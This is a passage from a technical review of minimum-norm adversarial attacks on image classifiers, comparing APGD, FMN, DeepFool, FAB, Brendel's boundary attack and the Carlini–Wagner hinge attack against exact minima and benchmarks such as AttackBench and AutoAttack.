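*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduces APGD, a version of PGD that sets the step size automatically. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole box in one step, and the updates include some momentum. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since that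 check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point so far.

In the example above, halving 0.01 twice gives steps of 0.0025, and one step from 0.01 then reaches 0.0125, which is inside the interval. But automatic step sizes don't always help in practice. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* reports an advantage over fixed steps on most models, while Doldo and colleagues found that APGD often did no better than plain PGD and sometimes did worse.

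### Binary search over ε

A tester can turn any fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack with a binary search over ε. Each run halves the interval, so six runs narrow a range of 0 to 16/255 to a width of 0.25/255. At 100 steps of PGD per run, this takes 1,200 queries. Doldo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 1,000 steps per run, which would raise the total to at least 12,000.

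The search is similar to bisecting τ in the hinge attack, but it has no c to adjust. It is valid in principle because enlarging the box never removes a solution, so an image that is vulnerable at one ε is also vulnerable at every larger ε, as Croce and Hein point out.

A real attack can miss a solution, though, and binary search then continues in the wrong half of the range. Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbation is 5/255 and PGD fails at 8/255. The search takes 8/255 as a lower limit, so its answer will be at least 60% too large even if every later run works perfectly. Random restarts reduce this risk but multiply the amount of computation.

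Failed runs also take the most time, since a run can stop at its first success but otherwise uses all its steps. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of only three steps to fool an ordinary ImageNet network at 4/255. The standard PGD programs in Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox don't check for success along the way, so they run every step. A binary search benefits from both early stopping and cycle detection.

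### A radius that moves at every step

A fixed-budget attack needs a whole run for each value of ε, the radius of the box around the original image. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) proposes the Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack, which instead updates ε in every iteration, before it updates the perturbation.

Until the first success, the program estimates how far away the boundary is from the linear formula:

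ε = ‖δ‖∞ + (lead) / (sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient)

After that, it adjusts the radius by a small fraction γ:

ε ← the smaller of ε(1 − γ) and the best size so far, if the network is wrong

ε ← ε(1 + γ), if the network is right

The program then moves the perturbation δ along the gradient and clips it to the new radius and the pixel range. The fraction γ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and falls to 0.0001, following half a period of a cosine. As γ falls, δ swings in and out of the misclassified region by smaller amounts and moves along the region's boundary.

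In the linear example, the first estimate is exact, and a large enough gradient step followed by clipping gives (0.5, 0.5) at once.

FMN adapts an earlier 2-norm attack by Rony and colleagues, which rescales the perturbation to the allowed size. Rescaling works poorly for the infinity norm because it needlessly shrinks coordinates that are already within the limit. For example, rescaling (0.6, 0.2) to a radius of 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.167), while clipping gives (0.5, 0.2).

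Like PGD, FMN replaces the penalty with clipping and has no c. Its radius serves the same purpose as τ, but FMN adjusts it after each step instead of after each run of gradient descent. FMN also largely avoids the error of up to 11% that the hinge attack's schedule can cause, because its last adjustments to the radius are tiny.

#### Step sizes in the wrong norm

FMN divides the gradient by its 2-norm and multiplies the result by a step size α, instead of using a sign step. If all 3,072 gradient entries were equally large, a step of α = 1 would move each coordinate by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 for the infinity norm, compared with 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms.

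With α = 10, a typical coordinate would move by 0.18, far beyond a radius of 8/255, so clipping returns it to the edge. The update then amounts to a sign step for most coordinates. But α decays along a cosine curve. In a run of 1,000 steps that starts at α = 10, the typical move drops below 8/255 after about 730 steps, and from then on coordinates with small gradients move less than the others.

The starting radius also matters. The published listing sets it to zero and immediately replaces it with the linear estimate. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later paper about tuning the attack, describes a version that starts with no limit so that the first steps can explore freely. If the first success has size 0.5 and the true minimum is 0.03, the radius takes about 55 consecutive successes to shrink to that minimum at γ = 0.05, or 8 at γ = 0.3.

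FMN also enlarges the radius after any step that fails to find an adversarial example, even if the current box contains one. If it finds one late in the run, it may not have enough steps left to shrink the radius much. With γ starting at 0.05, the last 100 of 1,000 steps can change the radius by only about 5% in total. On two robust MNIST models, Pintor and colleagues found that FMN produced slightly larger perturbations than a competing attack. They suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered its first steps.

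#### APGD with a moving radius

Scionis and colleagues combined the moving radius with APGD's step-size control in an attack they call APGD_min. The first radius again comes from the linear estimate. The radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far after a success and grows after a failure. In both cases it changes by a fraction that decays as in FMN. The update keeps APGD's sign step and momentum.

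The step size changes in proportion to the radius, so the tester doesn't have to find a suitable α. If the radius falls from 0.040 to 0.036, a step size of 0.020 falls to 0.018. At each review, the program can halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example.

At each review, APGD halves the step size if the loss isn't rising. With a fixed box, a loss that stops rising suggests that the steps are too long. But when the box is shrinking, the loss can fall simply because the perturbation has less room, so APGD may halve a step size that was fine. Scionis and colleagues don't report testing this.

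### Jumping to a flattened boundary

PGD and its relatives take many small steps towards the boundary, whereas DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point and jumps to where the boundary would then be. For the infinity norm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply the linear solution for the nearest rival class, recompute the gradients at the new point and repeat until the label changes. They then multiply the whole perturbation by 1.02 to make sure it crosses the boundary.

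DeepFool has no penalty term, no c and no τ, and it often needs very few steps. With two classes, it is a form of Newton's method for finding a point where the lead is zero, but the point it finds may not be the nearest one.

To see how far off it can be, take an input of two values, (0, 0.5), with the lead

2 − 3δ₁ + δ₂ − 4δ₁δ₂

The smallest perturbation that removes this lead is (0.5, 0.5). At the original input, however, lowering the second value locally reduces the lead, so DeepFool's first step is (0.5, −0.5), which leaves a lead of 1. At the new point, raising both values reduces the lead, and the second step adds (0.5, 0.5). The total is (1, 0), whose infinity norm is twice the minimum. Each step was the shortest possible under its own linear approximation, but the two steps canceled in the second coordinate and added up in the first.

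#### Pulling back towards the original

Croce and Hein designed their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, FAB, to correct this. At each iteration it flattens the boundary around the current point, as DeepFool does, and then computes two points on the flattened boundary: the one closest to the current point and the one closest to the original image. The next point is a weighted average of the two. The weight on the point closest to the original is

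(distance from the current point) / (distance from the current point + distance from the original)

with an upper limit of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The limit is there because the linear approximation is reliable only near the current point, and the original may be some way off. The program also steps slightly past the average, by 5% on CIFAR-10, to help cross the boundary.

Each time FAB finds an adversarial point, it moves 10% of the way back to the original in a straight line and continues from there. After the last iteration, it uses three forward passes to search the line between the original and the best result for a closer point that is still adversarial.

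On the example where DeepFool returned 1, FAB takes the same first step. On its second flattened boundary, the point closest to the original is (0.5, 0.5), the exact answer, but FAB gives it a weight of only 0.1, so the next point is (0.95, 0.05). Without the extra 5%, the first four successful perturbations have sizes of 0.95, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.61, and further iterations keep reducing the size.

FAB also handles the pixel limits exactly. In the earlier example, where the first value could rise by only 0.4, FAB's projection finds the smallest perturbation, (0.4, 0.8), in one step. DeepFool ignores the limit and clips afterwards, which gives (0.4, 0.5) and leaves a lead of 0.3. If it clips after every step, each further step removes only a quarter of the remaining lead, because the first value can no longer rise.

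The projection replaces both the hinge penalty and c, since every new point lies on or near the estimated boundary. FAB's backward move after a success serves the same purpose as lowering τ and uses the same factor of 0.9. But lowering τ affects only the largest coordinates, whereas the backward move shrinks all of them.

FAB has no step size, and rescaling the logits doesn't change its result, because the lead and its gradient change by the same factor. Without any adjustment, it reduced the accuracy of the network on which PGD had failed to 0.3%. Its main drawback is that it needs a gradient for every class to choose the nearest boundary. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes this takes a lot of time and memory, so Croce and Hein also offer a version that targets one likely rival class per run. That version needs only one gradient per iteration but can miss a closer boundary with a class it doesn't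 try. Both versions also need two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, while PGD needs one of each.

### Following the boundary from the far side

FAB starts at the original image and relies on the first few linear approximations to find the boundary. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class. This image may look nothing like the original. Their experiments used the closest such image in the dataset, measured in the 2-norm. A binary search of up to ten steps along the straight line between the two images then finds a point close to the boundary.

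From there, the attack follows the boundary towards the original. If b is the gradient of the lead at the current perturbation δ, each step s solves a small problem:

minimise ‖δ + s‖∞

subject to: b·s = −(lead), every value of x + δ + s lies between 0 and 1, and ‖s‖₂² ≤ r

The first condition puts the new point on the linear approximation of the boundary. (The published formula omits the minus sign. Without it, the step would double the lead instead of removing it.) The last condition limits the step to a trust region, a small region in which the linear approximation should hold.

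In the linear example, suppose the search reaches the boundary at (0.667, 0). With r = 0.01, each step can have a Euclidean length of at most 0.1. The best first step lowers the first coordinate by 0.032 and raises the second by 0.095, giving (0.635, 0.095). After six steps the search reaches (0.5, 0.5). The hinge attack moved along the same line when τ fell, but only because f and the penalty pulled in different directions. Brendel and colleagues compute the movement along the boundary directly, so they need neither c nor τ.

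The small problem still minimizes the norm, but b and the lead are fixed, so solving it takes no further passes through the network. General-purpose solvers were too slow and numerically unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues wrote their own for each norm. They report that these solvers add little to the running time. However, Pintor and colleagues found that Brendel's attack took more than twice as long per query as FMN for the infinity norm on CIFAR-10.

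Working near the boundary helps when a defence flattens the network's output around ordinary images. The hinge attack and PGD start in that flat region and may get no useful gradient, while this attack starts on the other side of the boundary. It is also easy to tune, because its only setting is the size of the trust region, and making that a hundred times too large or too small worsened the results by less than 15%.

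But the starting image determines which stretch of the boundary the search follows. In the earlier one-value example, the boundary lies at −0.3 and 0.6. A search that starts on the positive side stops at 0.6 because the trust region is too small to jump across the correctly classified region to −0.3. Brendel and colleagues ran each attack five times per image, and results were 15% to 19% worse with a single run and a single setting. Results for PGD and the Carlini–Wagner 2-norm attack worsened by about as much.

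## How close the methods come to the true minimum

In the paper that introduced the hinge attack, Carlini and Wagner tested it on 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, alongside the fast gradient sign method and iterative gradient sign. For the two gradient sign methods, they searched for the smallest limit ε at which the attack succeeded. The table gives mean infinity-norm distances.

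| Dataset | Target class | Hinge attack | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST | random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST | hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | easiest | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet | random | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | hardest | 0.01 | 0.03 |

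The hinge attack never failed. Iterative gradient sign failed on 1% of ImageNet images with a random target and 2% with the hardest target. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, succeeded with a random target on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images.

With random targets, the hinge attack's perturbations were 16% smaller than iterative gradient sign's on MNIST, 7% smaller on CIFAR-10 and about 40% smaller on ImageNet. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, they were 18% larger, so the abstract is wrong to describe the new attacks as "never worse" than earlier ones. Carlini and Wagner later call their infinity-norm results "comparable in quality to prior work", which is fairer.

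The hinge attack's lead over iterative gradient sign on ImageNet might have been smaller if the older method had used finer steps. Carlini and Wagner fixed its step size at 1/256, and the hinge attack's mean distance for a random target was only about one and a half such steps. The same step size may have helped the older method on CIFAR-10, because a move of 1/256 lands almost exactly on a value that an 8-bit image can store, so rounding barely changes the result. The hinge attack ends at arbitrary values and can lose accuracy when they are rounded.

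For the easiest target on ImageNet, all three attacks averaged a perturbation of 0.004, which is one step of an 8-bit image, so no attack could have done better. Carlini and Wagner write that they could get any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, but their averages for random and hardest targets are about 1.5 and 2.5 steps.

With random targets, defensive distillation raised the attack's mean distance from 0.16 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10. The paper calls the results approximately equal, though the CIFAR-10 distance grew by more than three quarters. The figure of 0.002 for the easiest CIFAR-10 target is probably a misprint. If the network classifies 80% of images correctly and each of those needs a change of at least one pixel-value step (1/255), the mean can't be below 0.003.

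### Exact minima on a tiny network

Comparing two attacks shows which is better, but both could be far from the minimum. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how far an attack's result was from the minimum. They used Reluplex, a program that takes a ReLU network and a distance and either proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance or returns one. They started from the result of the Carlini–Wagner attack and ran a binary search until the upper and lower limits on the minimum distance were less than 0.001 apart.

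Such proofs take so much computation that the network had to be tiny. It had three layers with 24 hidden units each, and it classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues took ten images and targeted all nine wrong classes for each, which gave 90 cases. They repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained copy of the network.

| Network | Cases finished | Attack's mean distance | Mean minimum | Mean improvement |
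|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

"Improvement" presumably means how much smaller the minimum was than the attack's distance, as a percentage of that distance. If so, the attack's distance was about 13% above the minimum, which would explain why the paper gives 12% in one place and 13% in another. The search tolerance of 0.001 is 2.6% of the mean minimum for the ordinary network.

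In many cases the attack missed the true minimum by much more than the average. The minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, so the result was 43% to 67% above the minimum. Misses also came in groups. For one image of a 9, the minima on the adversarially trained network were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's results.

Carlini and colleagues traced the worst misses to local minima. Gradient descent started in the wrong direction and converged to an inferior solution. When they first moved the image a small step towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it. Small random steps did not help much. A better substitute for the norm would probably not have fixed these cases, because the attack was searching in the wrong region.

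The 38 cases that Reluplex finished were also easier than average. The reported means imply that the attack's distance averaged about 0.078 in the other 52, nearly twice its average in the 38. Reluplex ran out of time on those 52, so nobody knows how far the attack's distances were above the minimum.

It's also unclear how much of this result applies to the hinge. The paper gives the objective as distance plus c times the logit difference, with no threshold. It says the attack was originally built for the 2-norm and was used in the experiments with the infinity norm, but it doesn't name a substitute for the infinity norm. Carlini had already published the hinge attack, so he probably used it here. But if the program followed the printed formula, the 11.6% is a result for the exact norm, not the hinge.

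The study supports using attacks to compare models. On the 35 cases that finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the mean distance the attack found by a factor of 4.3 and the true minimum by a factor of 4.2, so the attack overestimated the minimum by about the same proportion on both networks.

Exact solvers also found adversarial examples that projected gradient descent (PGD) missed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports adversarial examples within the allowed distance for images on which PGD had found none. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes one such image, a handwritten 8 with a perturbation limit of 0.1. The network still classified the image as an 8 under the strongest perturbation PGD found, but an exact solver found a perturbation that changed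 the classification to 2. The successful perturbations lay in a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, and the gradients did not point toward that corner.

### A larger set of exact minima

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made the same kind of comparison with about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained nine small networks per dataset, using three architectures and three training methods, and ran seven attacks on each. They then used an exact solver, MIPVerify, to search for the true minimum. The whole process took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

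This study tests a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack in which the threshold τ starts at 1 and falls after each success. The table shows MNIST results with the study's most thorough settings, averaged over the nine networks.

| Attack | Excess over the true minimum | Images within 1/255 of it |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | 10.9% | 54% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 52% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 48% |
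| Brendel and colleagues' attack | 18.5% | 59% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 44% |
| Fast gradient sign | 44.4% | 28% |
| Best result from all seven | 4.1% | 80% |

Marro and Lombardi multiplied τ by 0.95 after each success on MNIST. This schedule by itself can add at most 5.3%, so most of the 17.5% excess must come from runs that failed to find a solution that existed within τ.

The Carlini–Wagner attack's errors were also less predictable than PGD's. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack whose distances are always 10% too high is nearly as useful as an exact one, because a tester can correct for the error. They fitted a straight line between each attack's distances and the true ones. The line explained 97.5% of the variation for PGD and 91% for Carlini–Wagner.

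The Carlini–Wagner attack can be worth running even though it is worse on average, because it found smaller perturbations than the other attacks for some images. On CIFAR-10, the better of DeepFool and PGD for each image exceeded the true minimum by 4.7% on average. Adding the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced this excess to 2.5%, and also adding Brendel and colleagues' attack reduced it to 2.2%. On MNIST, adding the Carlini–Wagner attack to PGD reduced the excess from 11.0% to 8.0%.

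Two features of the study limit how far these results generalize. The networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and those for CIFAR-10 classified only 32% to 56% of images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver couldn't confirm a minimum. Those cases were probably harder than average, as in the Reluplex study.

The attacks also used different amounts of computation. Iterative gradient sign and PGD searched over up to 50 values of ε, with thousands of steps at each.

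### A common limit on queries

Exact solvers can't handle networks of realistic size, so Cinà and colleagues compared attacks with each other. Their benchmark, AttackBench, tests 33 implementations of infinity-norm attacks on five CIFAR-10 models. Each attack gets 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes separately.

The benchmark enforces the query limit by making the model return the correct class and a gradient of zero once an attack has used its queries, so the attack can't make further progress. It also stores the closest adversarial example from any pass through the model, so a hinge attack isn't penalized for discarding a good result or returning a bad final one.

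#### The optimality score

The score compares an attack's robustness curve with the best available one, which uses the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Let ε₀ be the limit at which the best curve reaches zero, and let ρ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images. Let A be the area under the tested attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and let A* be the area under the best curve. Then

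optimality score = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known distance on every image. It scores 0% if it never succeeds below ε₀.

For example, suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the best known distances are 0.02 and 0.04. The tested attack finds 0.03 and 0.04. Here ρ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.04. With every distance at or below ε₀, the area under a curve is just the mean distance, so A = 0.035 and A* = 0.03. The score is

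(0.04 − 0.035) / (0.04 − 0.03) = 50%

Adding a third image on which both distances are 0.2 raises ε₀ to 0.2, A to 0.09 and A* to about 0.087, which increases the score to 97%. The attack's error on the first image is unchanged, but the very robust third image has enlarged the scale. A score of 95% therefore doesn't mean that distances are 5% too long, and scores on different models aren't directly comparable.

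#### The hinge attack's scores

Cinà and colleagues list the infinity-norm Carlini–Wagner attack among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10, with an average score of 62.5%. The best attack, targeted APGD, scored 97.6%. It runs APGD against several likely wrong classes and keeps the closest result.

The 62.5% matches the average for the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). That version presumably uses the falling threshold, since the benchmark classes it as a minimum-norm attack. The results for each model also include the version in Rony's adversarial-library. In the table, the "hidden gradients" model uses a defence that makes gradients unreliable, and the "extra data" model was adversarially trained with additional generated images.

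| Attack | Ordinary | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated | Hidden gradients | Extra data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 99.5 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| APGD | 99.0 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 93.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| PDPGD | 96.4 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 |
| FMN | 96.9 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 98.7 | 90.4 |
| FAB | 97.7 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 98.4 | 78.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, adversarial-library | 61.0 | 77.0 | 0.6 | 81.4 | 94.9 | 63.0 |
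| Carlini–Wagner, ART | 42.3 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 57.9 | 81.1 | 62.5 |
| Fast gradient sign | 56.2 | 84.1 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 60.3 | 62.9 |

Both versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack did about as well on average as taking a single sign step and searching over its length, which needed only 60 queries. But the averages are misleading, because the adversarial-library version scored 94.9% on the model with extra training data, the same as PDPGD, and only 0.6% on the confidence-calibrated model.

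FAB's average also combines very different scores. It scored at least 96.6% on four models but 0.6% on the one with hidden gradients, where its flat approximation to the class boundary is of little use. The adversarial-library version of the hinge attack scored 81.4% on that model.

#### How much the limit explains

The benchmark's limit of 2,000 queries may be too small for an attack with three nested loops. Just one of Carlini and Wagner's 10,000-step runs would use ten times that many, so the benchmark uses shorter runs.

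This objection is plausible for the ART version, which used 1,961 queries on average, almost the full allowance. A good attack should succeed on every image when distance is unlimited, but this one found no adversarial example for 37% of images on the hidden-gradient model and 22% on the certified one.

The adversarial-library version's poor results are harder to explain by the query limit. It stopped after about 613 queries on the confidence-calibrated model, where it scored 0.6%, and after about 804 on the certified model. It fooled the confidence-calibrated model on every image, so the low score means that nearly all its perturbations were at least as large as ε₀. Most likely, the search found a large perturbation while τ was still high, then failed at a lower threshold and stopped. The query limit could have contributed indirectly if the shortened runs were too short to succeed.

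Small minimum perturbations on this model may have made the result look even worse. Scionis and colleagues later tested what appears to be the same model and found that its accuracy fell to zero by 8/255. If every image has a close adversarial example, ε₀ is small, and even a moderately large perturbation counts as a complete failure.

The 2-norm version of the attack also searches over c, but it has no threshold to lower. In adversarial-library it averaged 81.8%, well above the infinity-norm version's 63.0%. Most of that difference comes from two models:

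| Model | Infinity-norm version | 2-norm version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Certified defence | 77.0 | 58.2 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 0.6 | 81.3 |
| Hidden gradients | 81.4 | 79.0 |
| Extra data | 94.9 | 94.4 |

The infinity-norm version scored higher on the other three. The two norms have different best curves, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the large gaps on the ordinary and confidence-calibrated models are consistent with the view that the extra loop over τ makes the attack fragile.

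Marro and Lombardi compared attacks without a common query limit. The falling-threshold attack still did worse than PGD, with an excess of 17.5% against 11.0%, but much better than the single sign step. More computation seems to remove most of the disadvantage. None of these studies ran the hinge attack for its full number of steps on a large modern network, so how much it would gain there is unknown.

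Cinà and colleagues suggest that nearly all of the best attacks normalise or project the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and that the top-ranked ones shrink their steps as the search goes on. Only a few use Adam or momentum. Carlini and Wagner's published procedure relies on Adam and has no schedule for shrinking the steps.

An attack's score also depends heavily on its implementation, so a low score for one implementation is weak evidence against the method. APGD averaged 97.5% in its original version and 77.5% in ART, which by default restarts it five times and so uses up the queries before trying smaller limits. On ImageNet, the original version scored 39.1% and the adversarial-library version 97%. The original used cross-entropy as its loss, while adversarial-library used the logit difference divided by the spread of the logits.

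### Ensembles without a hinge attack

No single attack scored 100%, so Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) combined several. Their infinity-norm pool contains PDPGD, FMN and APGD_min, which they ran with two different losses. It has no hinge attack, although adversarial-library, where they got the existing attacks, includes the infinity-norm Carlini–Wagner attack. They don't explain why they left it out, but AttackBench's scores are an obvious reason.

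Each attack can run from its normal starting point, restart from up to five random points, or target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A program builds the ensemble by repeatedly giving more queries to the attack that raises the average optimality score most per added query, until the total reaches the limit. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The table lists how many queries each attack received, including restarts and targeted runs.

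| Attack | 4,000 in total | 8,000 in total | 12,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| APGD_min, cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| APGD_min, logit ratio | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |

In the largest ensemble, random restarts take 8,700 of the 12,000 queries and targeted runs take 100. Tripling the query limit from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average score on the 13 test models only slightly, from 99.29% to 99.57%.

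#### Comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the logit ratio, FAB, and Square, which needs no gradients. AutoAttack tests one limit ε at a time, so to compare whole curves, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε for each model and joined the points with straight lines.

The 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on 10 of the 13 test models. It averaged 99.57%, compared with 99.23% for AutoAttack. Some of this small difference could arise because AutoAttack's curve joins ten points with straight lines, so it is too high wherever the true curve dips below those lines.

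At the leaderboard's usual limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, AutoAttack did better than the ensemble on 8 of the 13 models, tied on four and did worse on one. On average, the ensemble left about 0.2 percentage points more images correctly classified. On one ImageNet model, accuracy was 33.1% under the ensemble and 32.2% under AutoAttack.

This second comparison doesn't depend on any pool. Every successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, so the attack that leaves fewer images correctly classified is stronger at that limit. The comparison favours AutoAttack, though, because Scionis and colleagues chose their ensemble to do well over the whole curve.

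The query counts are hard to compare because AutoAttack gives only one point on the curve, while the ensemble gives the whole curve with 12,000 queries. At the usual limit, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the test models, with robust models needing the most. For someone who needs only the leaderboard's figure, AutoAttack uses fewer queries and was slightly more accurate in these tests.

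### What a score relative to a pool can't show

An optimality score of 99.57% means that the ensemble nearly matched the best results of the pool it came from. It doesn't measure how close those results were to the true minimum. If every attack in the pool misses the same nearby adversarial example, the score stays the same.

Marro and Lombardi's exact minima show how large this hidden error can be. Together, their seven attacks found perturbations that were on average 4.1% above the minimum across the MNIST networks and 8.8% above it on one adversarially trained network. If those seven attacks made up the pool, their combined score would still be 100% on every network. The error could be larger or smaller on large networks, but it can't be measured there without exact minima.

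Adding an attack that finds smaller perturbations to the pool can also lower the scores of the existing attacks, even though they return the same perturbations as before. So the difference between targeted APGD's 97.6% in AttackBench and the later ensemble's 99.57% doesn't measure progress between 2024 and 2026, since the pools, models and query limits all differ.

Scionis and colleagues' pool contains only attacks that follow gradients, and they acknowledge that it can't reliably measure defences that hide gradients. On such a model, every attack might fail for the same reason while the ensemble still scores close to 100%. AutoAttack's Square attack gives some protection against this because it works without gradients.

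The missing hinge attack leaves a similar gap. A weak attack can improve an ensemble if it succeeds where the others fail, as the falling-threshold attack did on Marro and Lombardi's small networks. Testing this on large networks would require adding the attack to the pool, giving it enough queries and counting the images on which it finds the smallest perturbation.
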